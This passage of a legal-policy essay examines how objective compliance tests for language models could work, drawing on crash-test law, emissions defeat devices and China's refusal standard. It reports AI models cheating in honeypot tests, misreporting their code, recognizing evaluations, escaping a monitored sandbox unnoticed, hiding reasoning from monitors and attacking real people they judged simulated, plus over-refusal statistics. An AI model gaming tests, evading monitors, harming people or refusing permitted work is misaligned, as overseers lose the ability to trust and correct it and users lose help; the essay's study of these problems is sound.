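Many more suits have followed, and a San Francisco judge is handling a group of them together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) put the number at about two dozen. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related case brought for the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role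 won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet, after hearing the evidence, whether a chatbot's design was defective.

State governments have mostly taken a different approach. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida filed a similar one in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe and trustworthy when they were not. This avoids much of the argument over what counts as a defect, because the states can compare the company's statements with what it knew. But because the charge concerns the company's honesty, a developer that promised less would be harder to sue. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

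### Hindsight, causation and harm that has not happened yet

A jury in a case like *Raine* will read one conversation, knowing how it ended, but the developer had to set a policy for all conversations in advance. A threshold low enough to end Adam's conversations would also end those of some novelists, nurses and grieving relatives, and perhaps of some teenagers who had mentioned their suicidal thoughts nowhere else. None of these people will be in court. Adam's parents say that a reasonable company would have built in "hard stops" for conversations about suicide, and after a death almost any omitted precaution looks reasonable. Because people rarely sue over an answer they did not get, a developer that fears such verdicts has a reason to refuse too often.

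The developer's own documents add to the problem because they can be used against it. Adam's parents quote OpenAI's specification in their case against the company, much as the Department of Labor used SeaWorld's incident reports. A company that describes in detail how its model should behave gives future plaintiffs more breaches to allege than one that writes only "be helpful". Courts could reduce this effect by treating a thoughtful specification as evidence of care, but juries don't have to treat it that way.

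Causation is harder to prove for some alignment properties than for others. The suits so far concern what chatbots said to people who then died or killed, and even in those cases a person's own decision came between the conversation and the death. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a model gives out dangerous instructions that are also in a library, the developer will say that the attacker would have found them anyway. If a chatbot deceives a user about a mortgage, the user may lose money for years without ever learning why.

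The threat of damages also stops growing once the potential harm exceeds what a company can pay from its assets and insurance. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In that suit, four advocacy groups are asking a court in San Francisco to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX before such an incident happens. They cite thousands of reported cases in which AI models acted outside human control.

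Courts can sometimes act early. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in danger from her ex-boyfriend, who had just left a mental health facility. She said he would go back to using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. The danger was to a known person, and the order covered one account that OpenAI had already suspended, so compliance was easy to check.

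The advocacy groups will find it harder to get an order. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the main harm hasn't happened yet. They also need a remedy that a judge can enforce. An order to keep AI models under control would lead to the same dispute as in *LabMD*, with two experts disagreeing about whether x was necessary. An order to stop training larger models would be clear enough to enforce, but a single state judge would be deciding the future of an industry based on a prediction.

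## What an objective test of a language model would require

Objective terms are meant to prevent the kind of dispute between experts that troubled the court in *LabMD*. If Congress copied the clause from the vehicle statute into an AI law, an agency would need a test that met the Sixth Circuit's definition. The test would have to produce identical results when conditions are exactly duplicated, settle whether the product complies by a rational procedure, and rely on instruments instead of opinions. Tests of a language model can be repeated more exactly than crash tests with dummies. The other two requirements are harder to meet, and a test that met all three could still be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

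### Getting the same result twice

A chatbot that gets the same question twice will usually word its answers differently. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token it knows, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance matters. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

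p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a customer asks a language model whether a warranty covers water damage. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "no" with a probability of 70% and "yes" with 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of 84% and 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "no" approaches 100%.

It makes more sense for a laboratory to test a chatbot at the temperature customers get than at zero. The laboratory can ask each question many times and report how often the answer is false, with enough repetitions to keep sampling error small. Testing at zero would remove the chance, but if the shop runs its chatbot at 1, three customers in ten will hear that the warranty covers water damage, and the laboratory will never see that answer. The test would have the same weakness as the dummy with a solid steel chest. The laboratory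 can also fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws, so that a second laboratory gets the same draws.

Even at a temperature of zero, the usual software for running models gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight.

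The same model can answer the same question differently because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The scores the model computes for each possible next token therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

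Thinking Machines rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the calculations, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, although the engineers had not put much effort into making it fast.

The Sixth Circuit asked for identical results only when the conditions are exactly duplicated, and the load on the server is one of those conditions. An agency that tested a model through the public service could not duplicate the load, so developers would have much the same complaint as the truck makers in *Paccar*. If the agency required the repeatable software for compliance tests, developers would no longer have that complaint.

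Developers also change their products after release, which matters much more than rounding. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and ChatGPT then flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. An honesty test run the week before would have measured a model that people were no longer using. Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded answers from some Claude models, and one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

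An agency can deal with this by testing a fixed version of the model. It could require the developer to deposit a copy of the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behaviour), along with the serving software and the settings. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would let anyone check later that a copy is the one the laboratory tested. Two laboratories with the same hardware, software, weights and seed should get identical answers, which is a closer match than any two crash-test dummies have achieved.

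But a pinned test certifies only the pinned version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The same weights would therefore give different results on a test of refusals, depending on which product the laboratory tested. The agency would have to define the product as the weights together with the safeguards and standard instructions, and to say which changes require a new test. Developers would delay small fixes if every one required a new test.

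### What the procedure has to fix

A rational procedure has to demonstrate compliance decisively, which it can't do if two laboratories can both follow it and get different results because it left something open. For a language model, it would have to specify at least:

- the exact prompts, and any earlier turns of the conversation
- the system instructions, which are the text the operator gives the model before the user writes anything
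- the tools the model can use, such as web search, and the files and websites it will find
- the temperature, and how long the model may reason before it answers
- the number of attempts, and whether the average or the worst one counts
- the scoring rule, including what to do when the model refuses or the software crashes
- the pass mark

Even those that look like details can change scores a lot. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues altered only the formatting of their prompts, such as the spacing and the punctuation between parts of a question, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task changed by up to 76 percentage points. That model was small and is now old, and current models are probably less sensitive to punctuation.

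A language model's behaviour in a test can depend on whether the prompt says it is being tested. A honeypot is a test that tempts a model to misbehave, for instance by leaving an easy way to cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of such a test, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If the law allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on that line. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to be due to chance.

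The length of the conversation matters too, as GPT-4o's two self-harm scores in the *Raine* complaint illustrate.

For the scoring rule, there is a good example in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a second program watched their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made. But it had refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the 45% leaves those out. Counted over all the runs, the rate is

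0.45 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 16%.

Both figures are correct. An engineer who wants to know whether the monitor works needs the 45% figure, and someone who wants to know how often the model would escape needs the 16% figure. Legislators who set a limit of 20% would have to specify which figure it applied to.

Mistakes in the test environment can also decide the result. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could have solved it. The model being tested tried persistently to cheat, and it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. If that had been a compliance test, the developer would have blamed the setup, and the regulator could have answered that customers misconfigure things too. A written procedure would need to specify beforehand whether such a run counts, because NHTSA lost its seat belt case in 1998 over a single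 missing instruction, and a test of an AI agent involves many more instructions that could be left out.

### Whether a grader model is an instrument

Ordinary code can score some tests, such as whether an agent deleted a file, stopped within five seconds, or quoted a price that matches the shop's list. People have to write the rule, but after that nobody's opinion affects the result. In most alignment tests, however, the model produces free text. A program that searches for particular words cannot easily tell "the warranty covers water damage" from "many customers think the warranty covers water damage".

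Human raters can tell better answers from worse ones, but they often disagree about harder questions. In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues had people pick the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, two people agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. Researchers have since used models heavily as graders, and now check them on more demanding material. PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Its best grader model scored 0.83 out of 1 against the judgments of human experts, on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. On HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from that year, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

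Under the Sixth Circuit's definition, these results also count against grader models, though they are usually cited in their favour. Peck accepted a reading taken by eye only where nobody could disagree about the result, and human raters disagree one time in five. A grader that does as well as a typical rater has therefore matched the kind of opinion that the definition excludes.

Grading errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and a model lies in 1% of its answers. The measured rate of lying will be

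0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5.9%.

A model that never lied would still score 5%, so a legal limit of 2% would be impossible to meet. The agency could subtract the grader's errors if it knew the error rate, but that rate may change with each new model, and someone would have to check a sample by hand to measure it.

AISI faced this problem with an automated monitor that looks for cheating. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. They describe the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Researchers can work with a lower bound, but in enforcement it can only show that a model cheated too often, not that it complied.

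An agency might try to avoid these problems by freezing one grader model, publishing its weights and instructions, and defining compliance as a passing score from that grader. There is quite a strong case for calling the frozen grader an instrument. With the right software, it returns the same result for the same text every time. Officials have no discretion over the result, and discretion was what the Sixth Circuit objected to in NHTSA's promise of leniency. Developers can download the grader and check their models before release. The laboratory can calibrate it on answers with known labels, much as it calibrates a crash-test dummy by dropping its head onto a steel plate. The dummy is artificial too, and somebody had to choose 1,000 as the severity index limit.

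The objection is that a frozen grader still gives an opinion rather than a measurement. A sensor in a crash-test dummy's chest records the same deceleration whatever anybody thinks of the car. A grader's verdict on whether an answer is "misleading" depends on the wording of its instructions and on its training, which includes many people's judgments. If competent readers would disagree about an answer, the grader hides that disagreement by always giving the same verdict. Graders also have known biases, such as favoring longer answers. And a developer can train a model against a published grader until it produces whatever text the grader passes. Carmakers can also design for the dummy, but they don't adjust a car against it millions of times.

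I̶t̶ seems best to decide this by the question the grader has to answer.

An agency could use grader models if it broke the property down into narrow questions and showed that people agree on the answers. Nearly all readers would agree on whether a reply says that the warranty covers water damage, so a grader that answers this question does the same job as the person who checks whether a crash-test dummy stayed in the car. But readers would disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, and using a frozen grader to decide would only make one view official.

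A grader can also catch cheating that a person misses at first. Claude Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of almost zero in most of the environments that peralice tried. The few runs that the graders marked as cheating looked like bugs in the graders, but a closer reading showed that the graders were right. The model had said that its solutions used certain numbers, but the code used slightly different ones, which changed what the solutions did.

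### Benchmarks as research tools

Most existing tests of alignment properties are benchmarks that researchers built to compare models or to show that a problem exists. They resemble J963, the dummy specification, which was also meant for research. A benchmark typically specifies the questions and a scoring method but leaves users to choose the system instructions, the temperature, the number of attempts and sometimes the grader. That is fine for research, where one scientist can report these choices and another can vary them. In a compliance test, each open choice can change the result, as the unspecified stiffness of the dummy's neck could.

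There is also no agreement on what to measure. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask which standards could make the values of trustworthy AI workable when experts have not reached a technical consensus. They point out that some goals, such as fairness, have several conflicting technical interpretations. They list the difficulty of finding uniform evaluation criteria among the obstacles to requiring audits.

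An agency that wanted to turn a benchmark into a compliance test could standardize it more easily than NHTSA standardized its crash test dummy. Copying software is free and exact, so the agency would not need hundreds of drawings to give two laboratories the same grader. Keeping the test useful would be harder than it is with a dummy, which still works when carmakers know about it. Benchmark questions spread across the internet and end up in the text developers use to train their next models. The agency might therefore need to correct the test every few months, each time giving developers notice and time to comply.

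### Models that recognize a test

The Sixth Circuit left open whether the crash-test dummy predicted what would happen to a person. For cars, the answer depends on how closely the dummy matches a human body. A car can't react to being in a laboratory unless an engineer designs it to, but a language model reads everything in the test, so it may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

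Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that it rose from 1–2% of cases in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in an experimental model, and describes models that searched for the file containing the grading program. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains that when AISI researchers studied whether models would sabotage safety research in a simulated laboratory, they also had to measure how well the models could tell the simulation from real use.

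AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the newest figures. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already said that the model voices this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

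The 96% figure does not by itself show that suspecting a test changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that considers the possibility of a test has not necessarily accepted it, and one that accepts it may still behave as it otherwise would. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test just as often when real customers were using it, the suspicion could not make its behaviour in tests differ from its ordinary behaviour. A regulator needs to know how much the model's behaviour changes between tests and ordinary use.

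Anthropic publishes a measure of whether its models think they are being tested. Its staff use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of this belief. A score of 6 or more means that the judge linked the belief to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The judge is also answering a broad question, since two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a suspicion shaped a choice.

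Experiments differ on whether tests make a model look better or worse than it is. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert misbehaviour and that strengthening this awareness decreased it, so ordinary tests made the model look better than it was. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was about. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions.

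This may explain the result for Fable 5.2. The added line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour, and the second fact could have caused most of the effect. peralice also found that the model exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that was not built as a trap. Across all the honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. Outside the honeypots, the two seemed to lie and overclaim about equally often. If that holds up, a legal standard based on the honeypots would have given Fable 5.2 credit for an improvement that customers would hardly notice.

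Testers could once partly correct for a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and discounting the runs in which it mentioned a test. But *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, notes that one Claude model has acted on such awareness without any trace of it in the written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

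Testers with access to a model's internals can also look for the pattern of activity that goes with recognizing a test, suppress it, and rerun the test to compare the results. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, and that without it governments may soon be unable to verify strong claims about safety. Under a vehicle-style standard, the deposited copy of the weights would provide that access. But suppressing the pattern may disturb other parts of the model, and a developer whose model failed only after this change could say that the agency had tested a different product.

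Passing and failing also deserve different weight. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replays that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator can follow that advice and act on a failure, but vehicle-style certification depends on passes, and a pass is weaker evidence when the model recognized the test.

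### Published tests and secret ones

A test should be published to give fair notice, because a developer must be able to find out what the law requires. Under *Paccar*, a maker should also be able to run the test itself and rely on the result. But secrecy helps keep the test valid, because a developer that has the questions can train its model to answer them without making it more honest in general. This can also happen by accident, if the questions get into the training data.

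The law already allows a good deal of this kind of secrecy. A driving examiner doesn't announce the route beforehand, but learner drivers still know what they must be able to do. Fair notice requires that the developer can identify the requirement, but not that it can see each question in advance. The 1998 seat belt ruling supports this, because it would have let NHTSA test anywhere within a published range.

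An agency could apply that idea by publishing a program that generates test questions. For a warranty test, the program might combine thousands of products, policy terms and types of customer, with the seed determining which combinations come up. The agency would publish the program, the scoring rule and the pass mark, but keep the official seed secret until after the test. A developer could run as many samples as it liked beforehand, and if it failed the official test, it could use the released seed to reproduce the result exactly. The agency could also publish the seed's hash before the test to show that it had not picked a seed to catch a particular company.

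The official test would have to run on the deposited copy. If the agency sent its questions to the developer's servers, the questions would no longer be secret after the first use.

Secrecy does not prevent evaluation awareness, however. A model can recognize the style of a test without having seen the question before, and questions from a generator may be easier to recognize than most. To address this, OpenAI researchers have used real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking conversations from a recent product, removing the details that identify users, and having the new model respond from the same starting point. The material looks like ordinary use because it comes from real users, and it includes requests that invented questions may miss.

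Replaying real conversations has drawbacks as a legal test. The developer holds the conversations, so the agency would have to depend on the company it was checking or collect private messages itself. The agency could not publish the conversations, and a small developer with few users would have little to replay. Replay is probably more useful as a check on a published test than as a replacement for one. If a model does much better on the published test than on replayed conversations, the test's questions need to be improved.

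### Defeat devices

Since the 1970s, regulators of car exhaust have dealt with products that behave well only during tests. In the best-known case, researchers from West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2014 with onboard measuring equipment and found that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than they did in the laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The full emission controls worked during the test, but on the road emissions could reach 40 times the limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

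US regulations call this a defeat device. It is a feature that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" to adjust the emission controls, and makes them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include features needed to protect the engine and cases where the official test already substantially includes those conditions. Manufacturers must also describe all features of this type when they apply for certification, and Volkswagen had not disclosed its software.

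The 2007 EU regulation that governed the European cars defines a defeat device in very similar terms. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that software which detects the approval test and improves the emission controls during it is a defeat device, even if the controls occasionally work as well on the road. Two years later, the court applied the definition to software that could not recognize a test. That software ran one of the controls fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, a range that included the laboratory's temperature but not the outdoor temperatures in Europe for much of the year.

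The temperature case is more useful for AI because it depended on how the car performed in normal use. A legislature could similarly ban developers from releasing a model that is substantially less honest, or less willing to stop, in ordinary use than in the official test. Enforcing the ban would not require proof that the model had recognized the test.

The existing definitions would fit such a model badly, though, unless its developer had deliberately trained it to recognize official tests. Both refer to an element of design that senses something "for the purpose of" adjusting the controls. If a car's controls depend on temperature, someone at the company decided that they should, and the code shows it. But a model may behave differently under test without anyone having decided that it should. Training may produce the difference by itself, for instance if developers repeatedly reward good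 behaviour in situations that look like tests and include few other situations.

The US Clean Air Act prohibits selling a car part if one of its principal effects is to defeat emission controls and the seller "knows or should know" that buyers will use it that way. A rule for models could likewise depend on effect and knowledge. If a developer's measurements showed that a model behaved very differently in tests and in real use, and the developer released it without fixing or reporting the problem, it could not excuse the difference as an accident. Such a rule would give developers a reason not to measure the difference, so it would also have to require them to do so.

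After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would start testing cars in any conditions they could reasonably expect in normal use, without saying which. It kept the published test for certification and used the undisclosed ones to find defeat devices. An AI regulator could likewise use a published test to decide whether a model passes, and unannounced checks to find out whether it behaves differently in use. It should penalize a difference only when the model behaves worse in use than under test. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved better with real users than under test, so a limit that ignored the direction of the difference would have punished OpenAI for them.

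## Refusal: the property closest to a measurable standard

Refusal is easier to test than honesty or corrigibility because a tester can usually tell from the text of a reply whether the model declined, without working out what the model believes. China already has a national standard with numerical limits on refusals, which helps show how much of the property can be measured numerically.

### China's two limits

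The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers chatbots and other services that generate content for the public. These services must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" information, and must answer all others.

An appendix turns this rule into a test. The company builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank and check the replies by hand. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

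A model that refused every question would therefore fail. So would a filter that blocked every mention of Chinese politics, because the two question banks cover some of the same subjects. The bank of questions to refuse covers content that harms the national image, while the bank of questions to answer must include ordinary questions about China's image, political system and history.

The figures go back to February 2024, when TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document with the same banks, samples and percentages. That document made the percentages requirements in its main text, while the 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference".

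The standard is not formally binding. Its code, GB/T, marks a recommended national standard, which companies may choose whether to follow, while GB marks a mandatory one (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). But regulations from 2023 require providers of public chatbots to file with the government and undergo a security assessment, and the standard is meant to support that process. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a 2024 guide to the draft, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice. Companies run the tests themselves and submit their question banks with their applications.

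To get a license, companies must do more than pass their own test. They also give regulators accounts for testing the model before release, and may have to retrain it several times until the regulators are satisfied, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers. The regulators do not publish what they test. One company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and had passed after some "guessing", according to Euronews (2024). An American court would probably see a fair notice problem there, as the D.C. Circuit did when NHTSA failed Chrysler's seat belts on an unpublished condition. Official testing continued after the new standard took effect, according to *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, December 2025).

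Outsiders can rarely see how well Chinese models do on safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately.

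### The odds of passing

On a sample of 300, a 95% limit means that the model must refuse at least 285 questions. The result depends partly on which questions the testers happen to draw. Suppose the model refuses a share r of all the questions of this kind that it could face, and treat each question as an independent draw. The chance of passing is then

P(pass) = Σ_{k=0}^{15} C(300, k) × (1 − r)^k × r^(300 − k),

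where k is the number of questions it wrongly answers.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10.3% |
| 94% | 27.9% |
| 95% | 56.8% |
| 96% | 84.9% |
| 97% | 98.0% |

A model that refuses exactly the required 95% of such questions fails the test 43% of the time, while one that refuses 93% passes about 10% of the time. The over-refusal test has the same error rates, since it allows 15 wrong refusals in 300. A model exactly at both limits would pass both tests about a third of the time.

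A developer therefore needs a margin above the pass mark. To have a 95% chance of passing the refusal test, its model needs a true refusal rate of about 96.6%, and for a 99% chance it needs about 97.2%. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise, because provincial regulators often want higher scores than the standard requires. Developers would also need a margin above a stricter pass mark. If it were 97%, or 291 out of 300, a model with a true rate of 97% would pass 59% of the time, and a developer that wanted a 95% chance would need a true rate of about 98.2%.

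Unlike the truck makers in *Paccar*, a developer can work out its margin in advance from the sample size and the pass mark, both of which a regulator can publish.

The regulator can also shrink the margin by asking more questions, which costs very little compared with testing a truck. On a test with 2,000 questions and a pass mark of 94%, a model with a true rate of 95% would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass about 4% of the time.

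The Chinese test sets a minimum sample size but no maximum, and it doesn't limit how many samples a developer may draw. A developer whose model refuses 93% of the questions would have a 42% chance of passing at least once if it drew five fresh samples. A rule meant for enforcement would have to fix the sample size and the number of attempts beforehand.

### Who writes the questions

These calculations assume a fixed question bank, but in China each company writes its own. The bank of questions to refuse must cover 17 kinds of political and discriminatory content, with at least 20 questions on each, and the company must update it at least once a month. Two companies could follow these rules and write banks that differ greatly in difficulty, just as two builders could follow J963 and produce crash test dummies with different necks. A score of 96% on one bank would not mean the same as 96% on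 the other, or on the same company's bank a month later.

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the choice of questions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public sets of questions in August 2026. One set, XSTest, consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these. FalseReject also tests for over-refusal, but the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of its questions. Under a legal limit of 5%, all six models would pass if tested on XSTest and fail if tested on FalseReject.

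Refusal rates on the harmful requests ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%. These requests were made plainly, and models generally refuse less often when someone tries to get around their safeguards. Bit Wise points out that the Chinese standard does not require companies to test for such attempts.

Refusal rates also change from one model to the next. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on social and political topics from July to September 2025 and found a rate of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for its successor, GPT-5.

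A regulator could avoid the differences between companies' question banks by writing the questions itself. China may be moving that way. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that by July 2026 the authorities had started to build a state-led safety benchmark. It was meant to cover more than harmful content, including data leaks and false answers.

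But somebody still has to decide which questions a model should refuse. The 31 risks in the Chinese standard include undermining "social stability" and a catch-all for any other content the law prohibits. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to submit between 5,000 and 10,000 questions their models would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. No measurement can establish that a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests belongs in that question bank, but once officials include it, a tester can measure refusals of it as precisely as refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent. A numerical limit therefore does not restrain a government that wants to censor. In the United States, the First Amendment would have to do that.

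### What counts as a refusal

The Standardization Administration of China sets a minimum refusal rate without defining a refusal. Many replies are neither a plain refusal nor a full answer. A chatbot may warn the user and then give half of the procedure they asked for, or it may decline the question and answer an easier one.

Suppose a model clearly refuses 280 of 300 questions, clearly answers eight and partly answers twelve. It passes with a refusal rate of 97.3% (292/300) if partial answers count as refusals, but fails with 93.3% (280/300) if they count as answers. On the bank of legitimate questions, counting partial answers as refusals works against the model instead, because it makes the model look more over-cautious.

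Researchers have written rules for classifying ambiguous replies. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, counts a partial answer to a harmful request as compliance if it has substantive content. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, but counts a reply as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic without giving usable details. Jordan gives partial answers their own label and records a refusal only if two grader models agree. An agency could adopt any of these rules, as long as it published its choice.

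A written rule would not remove all disagreement about what counts as a refusal. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two trained annotators agreed on 97% of refusals and 79% of full answers, but on only 49% of partial refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a widely used refusal classifier, WildGuard, with the majority view of three annotators, and the two matched on 89.5% of replies. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification, or mentioned a limitation and then gave partial help.

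An agreement rate of 89.5% is good for research, but on a sample of 300 it leaves about 31 replies in dispute, and the Chinese limit allows only 15 failures. An agency could have people review the disputed replies, or leave out questions that tend to produce them. Leaving them out would make the test more objective but also easier to pass, because it could miss partial answers to dangerous questions, which can be as useful to an attacker as full ones.

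Grader models can also refuse to grade. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the grader declined to judge 34 of the 800 replies because of its own safeguards, so a person had to label them.

The agency would also have to decide how to count blocks by filters, which are separate programs that some providers use to stop a request before the model replies. Jordan counts these blocks separately from the model's own refusals, which makes sense for studying a model. For a law about products, a block should count as a refusal, since the user gets no answer either way. But the result would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it without the filter.

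### Narrow and broad categories

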